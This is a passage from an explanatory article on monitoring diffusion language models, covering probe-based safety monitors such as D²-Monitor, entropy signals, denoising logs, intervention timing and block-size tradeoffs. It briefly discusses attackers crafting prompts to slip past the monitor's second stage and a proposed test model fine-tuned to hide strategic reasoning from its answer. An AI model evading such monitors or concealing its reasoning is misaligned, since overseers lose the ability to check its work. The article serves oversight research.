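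The same applies to graders that assess the reasoning directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). The paper scored only correct answers to hard problems, where the model must have done the reasoning somewhere. Five autoregressive models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 95% of the maximum on both scales.

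This kind of grader could work on a single canvas and would probably detect a missing step. In tests, the coverage score fell when Emmons and colleagues deleted an important step. But the grader can't determine when the model wrote a step. For example, "The squares run from 21² to 28², so there are 8" has the same coverage whether the model settled the squares or the 8 first.

### Probes that read every step

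A monitor must examine the denoising steps to detect what happened during them. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) does this with probes, which read a network's activations instead of its text.

In an autoregressive model, each generated token adds one set of activations. A diffusion model processes the whole response at every denoising step, so a probe can take a new reading of it each time. D²-Monitor averages the activations over all positions to get one vector per step, and a linear probe gives each vector a score. The sign of the score shows whether the probe classifies the request as safe or harmful, and its size shows how far the vector is from the boundary between the two.

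Liu and colleagues found that the linear probe makes more mistakes when many steps fall close to this boundary. They call these hesitation steps and count them:

$$n_\tau = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|d_s| < \tau\,\big]$$

Here $d_s$ is the score at step $s$, $S$ is the number of steps, and $\tau$ is the distance that counts as close. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the count exceeds a limit $\lambda$, a larger probe decides. Otherwise, the linear probe decides by majority vote over all steps.

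Suppose a run has six steps with scores of −2.1, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6, where positive means harmful. With $\tau$ at 0.5, steps 2, 3 and 4 are hesitation steps, for a count of 3. If $\lambda$ is 2, the monitor sends these three steps to the larger probe. If $\lambda$ is 3, the linear probe's majority vote classifies the request as harmful, four steps to two.

A high hesitation count doesn't necessarily mean that the model is undecided, because the count only describes where the activations lie relative to the probe's boundary. It is still a useful warning. When Liu and colleagues grouped runs by the count, the linear probe scored about 30 points lower in the group with the most hesitation steps than in the group with the fewest. They don't know why some runs stay near the boundary.

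### How much do the steps add?

The tests covered four LLaDA models: the original base and instruction-tuned versions, LLaDA-1.5, and the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA-2.0-mini. In the main setting for the robustness tests, the sampler produced a 128-token response over 32 steps, accepting four tokens per step.

The results on WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to get around safety training, show how much of the improvement comes from the extra steps. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The "larger probe" is a small two-layer network, the same kind D²-Monitor uses for its second stage here.

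| Model | Linear probe, last step | Linear probe, average of all steps | Larger probe, last step | Larger probe, average of all steps | D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 89.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 89.4 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 80.4 | 83.4 |

Using all the steps instead of only the last one adds 0.8 to 2.8 points with the larger probe. The linear probe gains up to 3.3 points but loses half a point on LLaDA-1.5. D²-Monitor adds another 1.1 to 3.0 points to the larger probe's average over all steps. Part of this gain comes from training the second probe only on runs with hesitation steps, and part from using it only on difficult cases.

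The benefit of the extra steps is less reliable on unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on two other datasets, with the original base and instruction-tuned models. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations, averaging over all steps improved the linear probe by 4.0 and 1.3 points. On OpenAI-Moderation, it lowered the score by 1.5 and 2.5 points. D²-Monitor beat every other probe in all these comparisons, but it had some help. Its two thresholds, $\tau$ and $\lambda$, came from a search on a sample of the new dataset. (The choice made little difference, according to Liu and colleagues.)

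D²-Monitor kept its lead without retraining when the number of tokens per step, the response length, or the rule for choosing which tokens to accept changed. This matters because users of diffusion models can change all of these settings.

The labels in all three datasets describe the user's prompt, so the probes learn to recognise harmful requests, which a monitor can check for before the first denoising step. These results therefore don't show that the monitor can catch a model misbehaving. To find out whether the denoising steps reveal a hidden plan or a misleading argument, researchers would need examples labelled by what the model did.

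A comparison with a text monitor supports this caution. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard, a safety classifier with about a billion parameters, on the same data. It reads only the text of the request, not LLaDA's activations. On WildGuardMix it scored 89.9, about the same as D²-Monitor. When both were trained on WildGuardMix, Llama Guard did better on the unfamiliar datasets. It scored 80.4 on ToxicChat and 74.5 on OpenAI-Moderation, while the best D²-Monitor version for LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored 75.3 and 70.5.

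D²-Monitor's clearest advantage is that it needs little compute. It uses fewer than a million parameters on average and reads activations that the model computes anyway, while Llama Guard needs a separate model call for every request. A developer could therefore run D²-Monitor on every request and use a text monitor only for selected cases.

An attacker might also try to write prompts that keep the activations away from the boundary, so that they never reach the larger probe, a risk Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Existing attacks tend to have the opposite effect. On WildGuardMix, adversarial prompts made up 64 to 88% of the cases sent to the larger probe, compared with 47% of the whole dataset. However, the writers of those prompts weren't trying to evade this monitor.

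### Does low entropy mean a correct answer?

A log of the sampler's decisions could include the entropy at which it accepted each token, a signal that takes fewer resources to monitor. To test whether lower entropy goes with correct answers in DiffusionGemma, Asaria and colleagues summarised each run's entropies in one number and measured how well that number separated right answers from wrong ones.

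The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct run has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths problems | 0.749 | 0.602 to 0.879 |
| Short factual questions | 0.471 | 0.383 to 0.544 |

For maths, entropy is a useful but imperfect signal of whether an answer is right. When a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong answer has the lower entropy about a quarter of the time. This estimate is imprecise because the test used only 20 different problems, with five runs of each. When Asaria and colleagues divided the maths runs into three groups by entropy, accuracy fell from the lowest-entropy group to the highest.

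For factual questions, the signal was no better than chance. One plausible reason is that a wrong maths answer often follows a high-entropy step, while a model can produce a wrong date with low entropy. A developer could use entropy to decide which maths solutions need a second check, but it wouldn't help with factual answers.

Mixing the two kinds of task could hide this failure. Suppose maths answers are mostly right and have low entropy, while factual answers are mostly wrong and have high entropy. Low entropy would then appear to predict correct answers in the combined data, even if it predicted nothing within either task. Asaria and colleagues therefore analyse each task separately.

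The sampler also limits what the signal can show, because it accepts tokens only when their combined entropy is low. The monitor has to rely on the small differences in confidence that remain among the accepted tokens. Autoregressive models provide this kind of signal too, since they also give each token a probability.

Liu and colleagues compared entropy with their hesitation count on ToxicChat. They used each signal to select half the cases for the larger probe, then measured how much more accurate it was than the linear probe on those cases. The advantage was 12 to 14 percentage points with the hesitation count but only about 7 with entropy. A probe's own scores are therefore a better guide to where it will fail than the model's uncertainty about its next tokens.

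### Can old probes read a new model?

A company that replaces an autoregressive model with a diffusion model may already have probes for the old one. To test whether such probes still work, researchers trained probes on Gemma 4 and applied them unchanged to DiffusionGemma. The probes covered 56 concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait, and most had at most 1,024 training examples.

The probes largely kept their accuracy, even though the two models' activations differed a lot, especially in the higher layers. Both the retraining and the switch to bidirectional attention contributed to the difference. So the activations can change substantially overall while the directions that separate clickbait headlines from ordinary ones stay usable.

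In another test that supports this result, the researchers took directions in Gemma 4's activations that correspond to concepts such as happiness and added them to DiffusionGemma's activations as it wrote. A judge that didn't know which text was which could usually pick out the steered one. These directions therefore affect what DiffusionGemma writes, as well as being readable.

Probes trained on DiffusionGemma itself, with attention in both directions, separated the concepts slightly better still. The improvement could come from seeing the text on both sides of a word or from DiffusionGemma's extra training.

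The test is weaker evidence about whether probes work on a canvas that is still forming, because the probes classified ordinary passages and an early canvas consists mostly of random tokens. Liu and colleagues showed that probes can work on LLaDA's unfinished responses, but they trained them on activations from LLaDA's own denoising steps. A developer would need to test a Gemma probe on unfinished canvases before relying on it during denoising.

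The result also depends on DiffusionGemma having started as a Gemma model. LLaDA's developers trained the original LLaDA from scratch, so it has no autoregressive predecessor whose probes could be reused.

### What should a denoising log contain?

A monitor that reads text could read the drafts as well as the finished response. With 16 steps and 256 positions, one canvas produces 4,096 token entries, 16 times as many as the finished text. If the log contains the eight most likely tokens at each position for every step, that becomes 32,768. A response of four canvases would then have about 131,000, plus their probabilities.

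Storing the denoising steps is cheap at this scale, but Engels and colleagues warn that including them would make monitor prompts much longer and more expensive. They suggest leaving out repeated tokens and tokens similar to the finished text, and say it is an open question whether the remaining tokens would help a monitor at all.

The second filter is risky. In the squares example, it could remove the wrong answer 9, and with it the evidence that the model had changed its answer. Removing exact repetitions is safer, because a reader can restore them.

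A minimal log for DiffusionGemma could therefore record only changes in the most likely token at each position. Each entry would store the position (8 bits), the step (6 bits), the new token (18 bits) and its probability (16 bits), for a total of 6 bytes. If each position changes three times on average, which is a guess, a canvas would need 768 entries, or about 4.6 kilobytes.

Such a log would show whether the answer settled before the reasoning. It would also have caught the 3 that later became "Gold", because the 3 was the most likely token for a while. It would miss candidates that never took the lead, including the boosted letters in the letter puzzle. Different questions need different logs:

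| What an auditor wants to know | What the log has to hold | Size for 16 steps of one canvas |
|---|---|---|
| When did each position settle? | the step of its last change | 128 bytes |
| Which words came and went? | every change of the most likely token | 4.6 kilobytes, with three changes per position |
| What did each step pass to the next? | every canvas, and all tokens above 3% with their probabilities | 44 kilobytes, with two such tokens per entry |
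| How did a probe score each step? | one number per step | 32 bytes |

The 44-kilobyte log is complete only if the developer runs the restricted version of DiffusionGemma, in which tokens below 3% lose their individual weights. An auditor would also need the less likely tokens to recompute the standard version's activations exactly. The restriction is therefore also useful for making a complete log small enough to keep.

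All these logs also need the sampler's settings, including the temperature schedule, the entropy limit and the number of steps. For the smaller logs, it would help to mark which positions the sampler accepted at each step. Recording this takes little computing time. Asaria and colleagues did so for their whole study in about 0.9 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

With plain masked diffusion, an auditor needs only the finished text and the step at which each token was unmasked to reconstruct the input at every step. The auditor could then rerun the network on those inputs and apply a probe that didn't exist when the model wrote the response. The rerun would take as much computation as the original.

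A provider could store even less by keeping only the prompt, settings and random seed, and repeating the run on request. This is riskier for diffusion than for autoregressive text. When an auditor checks autoregressive text, the saved tokens supply the correct input at every position, so a rounding error at one position doesn't affect the input to the next. In a repeated DiffusionGemma run, a small error could change one draft and then every draft after it. The auditor could check that the final text matches, but this wouldn't show that the drafts match, because different series of drafts can lead to the same finished canvas.

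To test whether any of these logs helps a monitor, researchers need a model whose answers conceal some of its reasoning. Engels and colleagues suggest fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising but keep this reasoning out of its answer. One monitor could read only the answer, and another could read the log as well. If the second caught more cases without raising more false alarms, that would be direct evidence for keeping logs.

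### When can a monitor step in?

A monitor can check an autoregressive model's text after every token and stop the model in the middle of a sentence. DiffusionGemma's tokens aren't final until the whole 256-token canvas is finished, so a monitor that reads only finished text has four chances to intervene in a 1,024-token response instead of 1,024. If the whole response fits into one canvas, the monitor can't check any of it until all of it has been generated.

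This doesn't have to put users at risk, because the provider can hold each canvas back until the monitor has approved it. Likewise, if an agent's canvas contains a command to delete a file, the server can wait for approval before running it. The wait for the text is short because DiffusionGemma usually finishes a 256-token canvas in 12 to 16 passes, while an autoregressive model needs 256. The monitor's running time adds to this wait.

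A monitor that reads the denoising steps could intervene earlier, even after the first pass, but the draft may not resemble the finished text. In the squares example, it would have seen a wrong answer that the model corrected three steps later. Stopping at the first suspicious word would therefore cause false alarms, and on a typical canvas it would save at most 15 passes. An early warning might be better used to start a more thorough check while the model finishes the canvas.

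D²-Monitor would suit this arrangement. Its linear probe can run during generation, and the count of hesitation steps can only go up, so once the count passes the limit, the larger probe is certain to be needed. But the published version gives that probe the whole stretch from the first hesitation step to the last, so the final decision still can't be made until the run ends.

If the monitor rejects a finished canvas, the provider can delete it and have the model write another. In standard DiffusionGemma, nothing from the rejected canvas carries over to the next attempt. With a decoder such as B3, the model may already have started the next canvas based on the rejected one, so the provider would have to delete that draft too.

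ProSeCo and Multi-Block Editing can rewrite a block after later text appears, so a monitor that approved the original wording would have to check the block again. If the user has already received the first version, or an agent has already acted on it, the second check comes too late.

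## Would smaller blocks give a better record, and at what cost?

Smaller blocks leave a more detailed record, because their boundaries fix the order of more words. In published tests, they have usually improved the text as well. But they slow down decoding, and speed is the main reason for using diffusion.

### Perplexity by block size

Arriola and colleagues trained BD3-LM with blocks of 4, 8 and 16 tokens and compared it with an autoregressive model and with MDLM, a masked diffusion model without blocks. They measured perplexity, where lower is better, on two datasets, including OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

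| Model | One Billion Words | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 22.83 | 17.54 |
| BD3-LM, blocks of 4 | 28.23 | 20.73 |
| BD3-LM, blocks of 8 | 29.83 | 21.68 |
| BD3-LM, blocks of 16 | 30.60 | 22.27 |
| MDLM, no blocks | 31.78 | 22.98 |

On both datasets, blocks of 4 close about 40% of the gap between MDLM and the autoregressive model, and blocks of 16 close about 13%. The researchers trained the model on whole texts for 850,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on each block size for another 150,000. A developer could therefore shrink a model's blocks late in training.

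The true differences may be smaller than those in the table. The diffusion models' figures are upper bounds that loosen as blocks grow, so they probably overstate MDLM's perplexity the most. The advantage of smaller blocks also varies with the text. On seven datasets that the models had not trained on, blocks of 4 had lower perplexity than MDLM on four and higher perplexity on three.

Another test avoids the problem with the bound. Arriola and colleagues generated 300 texts of 1,024 tokens with each model and measured their perplexity using GPT-2 Large, an older autoregressive model. The autoregressive model's texts scored 14.1 and MDLM's 46.8. BD3-LM's scored 33.4 with blocks of 16, 30.4 with blocks of 8 and 25.7 with blocks of 4. GPT-2 may assign lower perplexity to autoregressive text because it is autoregressive too, but the ranking is the same as before.

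All these models used about a thousand passes per text, so the diffusion models saved no passes compared with the autoregressive one. The results show how small blocks affect quality when a model writes slowly, but not when it writes many tokens per pass.

### What blocks do for LLaDA

LLaDA learned from whole texts, so its results show the effect of blocks in the sampler alone. Nie and colleagues tested three ways of choosing which tokens to keep, using the maths problems of GSM8K, 512 answer positions and two tokens per step:

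| Sampler | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.3% | 72.0% |
| Most confident tokens first | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Most confident tokens first, in blocks of 32 | 64.4% | 73.8% |

The collapse to 12.9% happens because the fine-tuning data is padded with end-of-text tokens, which the confidence rule reproduces in the answers when decoding isn't divided into blocks. Developers can't simply remove the padding, because LLaDA learns from it to control the length of its answers.

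Blocks did not help the base model, which was trained without padding. Even the instruction-tuned model scored only 1.8 points higher with blocks and the confidence rule than with random choice and no blocks. So in this test, blocks mainly corrected a fault in the confidence rule.

A later comparison also found a large benefit. Lee, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *DyLLM*, ran LLaDA and Dream on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, with and without blocks of 32:

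| Tokens per step | LLaDA, no blocks | LLaDA, blocks | Dream, no blocks | Dream, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.07% | 77.79% | 42.30% | 75.59% |
| 2 | 54.36% | 74.68% | 40.41% | 67.12% |
| 4 | 50.19% | 66.41% | 39.12% | 48.45% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the finished text on the left, which they say gives the model a stable start, whereas refining a whole text at once is harder. Padding could also explain at least part of the gain. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but they could be separated by a run without blocks in which the sampler may not accept end-of-text tokens early. LLaDA's score without blocks also evidently depends heavily on the set-up, since even at two tokens per step it is far above the 12.9% in the earlier test.

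The table also shows that, with block size unchanged, LLaDA scores 11 points lower and Dream 27 points lower when they write four tokens per step instead of one. The record also loses detail, because more tokens share each step.

### Six block sizes compared

Neither of these comparisons shows which block size is best. In *AdaBlock-dLLM*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six block sizes on GSM8K with the instruction-tuned LLaDA. Each answer had 512 positions, and the sampler accepted every token in the current block whose confidence was at least 0.9. The last column is the share of token pairs in a 512-token text whose order the block boundaries do not determine.

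| Block length | Accuracy | Tokens per second | Average passes | Pairs with open order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.2% | 43.0 | 189 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 80.6% | 60.0 | 136 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 74.7 | 109 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 77.6% | 85.0 | 95 | 6.1% |
| 64 | 77.3% | 89.4 | 92 | 12% |
| 128 | 70.7% | 81.2 | 101 | 25% |

Reducing the block size from 64 to 4 raises accuracy by 3.9 points and cuts the speed by about half. Blocks of 16 are only 12% slower than blocks of 32, are slightly more accurate, and leave half as many pairs open.

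Blocks of 128 are worse than blocks of 64 on every measure, including speed. Lu and colleagues explain that the words in a large block fit together less well while it is forming, so fewer of them reach the confidence threshold at each step and the sampler needs more passes.

When the sampler accepts only one token per step, using smaller blocks doesn't slow it down. It generates about 16 tokens per second at every block length, while accuracy still falls from 80.9% with blocks of 4 to 71.0% with blocks of 128.

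Results on other tasks vary more. Lu and colleagues also ran LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on GSM8K, MATH and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. With one token per step, blocks of 16 scored higher than blocks of 64 in eight of the twelve comparisons and at most 0.6 points lower in the other four. Most of the differences were small, but LLaDA-1.5 scored 38.2% on MBPP with blocks of 16 and 23.2% with blocks of 64.

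### Boundaries that follow the text

A fixed boundary can fall anywhere, even between "drive" and "slowly". The sampler has to choose "drive" before it can fill the next position, even if the network gives "slowly" a much higher probability. Lu and colleagues point out that the sampler therefore wastes passes by putting off easy tokens in the next block, and makes mistakes by filling hard positions in the current block too early.

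Their method, AdaBlock, tries to end each block where a step in the text ends. It needs no extra training. Before the sampler fills the first position of a new block, AdaBlock sets the block's length:

1. It takes the network's current predictions for the next stretch of text, which is a quarter as long as the response so far.
2. It looks for predicted line breaks in this stretch and picks the one with the highest confidence.
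3. If that confidence is at least 0.3 (0.5 for Dream), the block ends at the line break.
4. Otherwise, the block has a default length, such as 32 tokens.

Suppose the response has 120 tokens so far. AdaBlock checks the next 30 positions and finds a predicted line break at the nineteenth, with a confidence of 0.45, so the next block will have 19 tokens. If the confidence were 0.2, the block would have 32 tokens.

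With a default block length of 32, AdaBlock raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 80.6% and reduced its speed only from 85.0 to 83.5 tokens per second. Fixed blocks of 8 reached the same accuracy, but at 60.0 tokens per second.

Shorter blocks alone don't explain AdaBlock's gain in accuracy. With a default block size of 64, its blocks averaged 34 tokens and its accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 77.6% for fixed blocks of 32. The largest gain that Lu and colleagues highlight, 5.3 points, came from a run with the same default and an approximate cache. They think blocks that follow the text depend less on one another, so outdated results in the cache do less harm. In other settings, the change in accuracy was often below one point and sometimes negative. Dream gained little on most tests, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its autoregressive origins.

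Line breaks were also much more useful than punctuation. In a test with a cache and a default block size of 32, accuracy was 74.5% without AdaBlock and 78.5% when AdaBlock used line breaks. Using full stops instead gave no improvement, and using commas added 0.6 points. A new line in a GSM8K solution often starts a new step of the calculation, so the benefit seems to come from following reasoning steps rather than sentences.

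### Would such boundaries be easier to read?

Block boundaries at the ends of steps should help a reader tell which step the model settled first. If a solution gives a reason on one line and draws the conclusion on the next, a boundary between the lines guarantees that the model settled the reason first. With fixed blocks, a boundary falls there only by chance.

AdaBlock provides this guarantee only some of the time. The length of its search window is a quarter of the length of the response so far, so it can't detect a 20-token step until the response has 80 tokens. Before then, it usually gives a step of this length a block of the default size. A calculation and its result also often share a line, as in "2 / 2 = 1", and then their order isn't guaranteed.

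AdaBlock's boundaries are also harder to find than those of fixed blocks, which a reader can locate by counting tokens. AdaBlock sets a boundary from a predicted line break, and the confidence in that prediction may be only 0.3. The network can change the prediction while the sampler fills the block, so line breaks in the finished text don't reliably mark the boundaries.

If the block lengths weren't saved, a reader with the model, the prompt and the sampler's settings could still recompute them, provided the sampler used no cache. At the start of each block, the network's input is the finished text followed by masks, so one pass per block reproduces the predictions that set its length. Saving the lengths would be simpler and takes about two bytes per block.

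Lu and colleagues measured accuracy and speed, so their results don't show whether people or monitors can follow such a record more easily. As a first test, without a monitor, researchers could mark the reasons and conclusions in a set of solutions and count how often a block boundary separates them, once with AdaBlock and once with fixed blocks of the same average length. They could then check whether a monitor given the boundaries is better at spotting answers that settled before their reasons.

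### Why large blocks are faster

A GPU has to load the model's weights from memory on every pass. When it serves a single user, loading the weights takes longer than the calculations, so extra tokens add little time to a pass. Google DeepMind found that, on an H100, a DiffusionGemma pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time as a Gemma 4 pass over one token. Much of the increase comes from the mixture of experts, because the 256 tokens together use about 84 different experts in each layer, compared with 8 for a single token.

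Smaller blocks limit how many tokens a pass can produce. If a block has $L$ tokens and takes $s$ denoising steps, plus one pass to store the result, then

$$\text{tokens per pass} = \frac{L}{s+1}$$

With 256 tokens and twelve steps this gives 19.7, which matches the average that Google DeepMind reports. Blocks of 32 could never reach this figure, because even with a single denoising step they would produce only 16 tokens per pass. Blocks of 4 could produce 2 at most. (A decoder that stores one block while it starts the next, as ECHO does, could avoid the extra pass.)

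A rough calculation suggests that moderately small blocks could still be fast. If a model like DiffusionGemma finished blocks of 32 tokens in four steps, it would produce 6.4 tokens per pass. Each pass would take between the 4.9 milliseconds that Gemma 4 needs for one token and the 13.6 milliseconds that DiffusionGemma needs for 256, so the speed would be between 470 and 1,300 tokens per second. Gemma 4 reaches 303 tokens per second with speculative decoding, in which a lightweight drafting method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them.

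This estimate assumes that four steps are enough and that the developer trains the model for the shorter blocks. DiffusionGemma accepts few tokens at the start and end of each canvas, so smaller blocks would also add more of these slow stretches.

A busy provider has less to gain from 256-token blocks than someone who runs the model alone on one GPU. With many users, the GPU can load the weights once for all the requests, so it has less spare capacity for a large canvas. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 with speculative decoding begins to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma, though Google DeepMind had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma for such loads.

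DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time with the same weights, which restores the full sequential record. Google DeepMind tested both modes with written reasoning switched on:

| | DiffusionGemma, 256-token canvases | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, competition maths | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
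| LiveCodeBench v6, programming | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 with speculative decoding |

Decoding that leaves a complete record scores higher on all three tests but runs at about a seventh of the speed. Attention and sampling change along with block size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of block size.

### Why developers use blocks

The stated reasons for using blocks are practical. Arriola and colleagues wanted to generate text of any length, reuse computation and lower perplexity. They warn that small blocks can bring back the speed limits of autoregressive models. They also say that the best size depends on the task, and that larger blocks give more control over the text. Nie and colleagues needed blocks to repair the confidence rule, but did not use them on some tests, such as the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

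Google DeepMind gives similar reasons for DiffusionGemma's canvases. The diffusion method works on sequences of fixed length, so the model produces open-ended text by writing one canvas after another. Because each canvas is fixed before the next begins, the model never has to encode earlier text again, which keeps the compute needed for long reasoning manageable. The model processes so many tokens at once to gain speed. The report's remark on interpretability is about the self-conditioning vectors, not the length of the canvas.

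The readable order between blocks is thus a by-product, and none of these reasons would lead a developer to protect it. It could disappear if developers found another way to get the same benefits. For LLaDA on GSM8K, random choice without blocks already comes within 1.8 points. Methods such as ProSeCo improve quality by revising finished text.

Caching may not need blocks either. DyLLM stores results for every token and repeats most of the computation only for tokens whose attention output has changed noticeably since the previous step. On an Nvidia B200, a newer chip than the H100, Lee and colleagues ran LLaDA on GSM8K at 31 tokens per second without a cache, 127 with the faster of two block-wise caches, and 185 with DyLLM, at similar accuracy. They apparently still decoded in blocks, since the baseline in their main tests has the same 77.79% accuracy as the block-wise run. If so, they used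 blocks for accuracy, and the cache would work without them.

Developers who do value the record can switch decoding modes without needing a new model. Google DeepMind suggests that a provider could send each request to DiffusionGemma's diffusion mode or its autoregressive mode, depending on the task's difficulty and how quickly the user needs an answer. A provider could also send requests that need close monitoring to the autoregressive mode, and accept its slower speed only for those requests.
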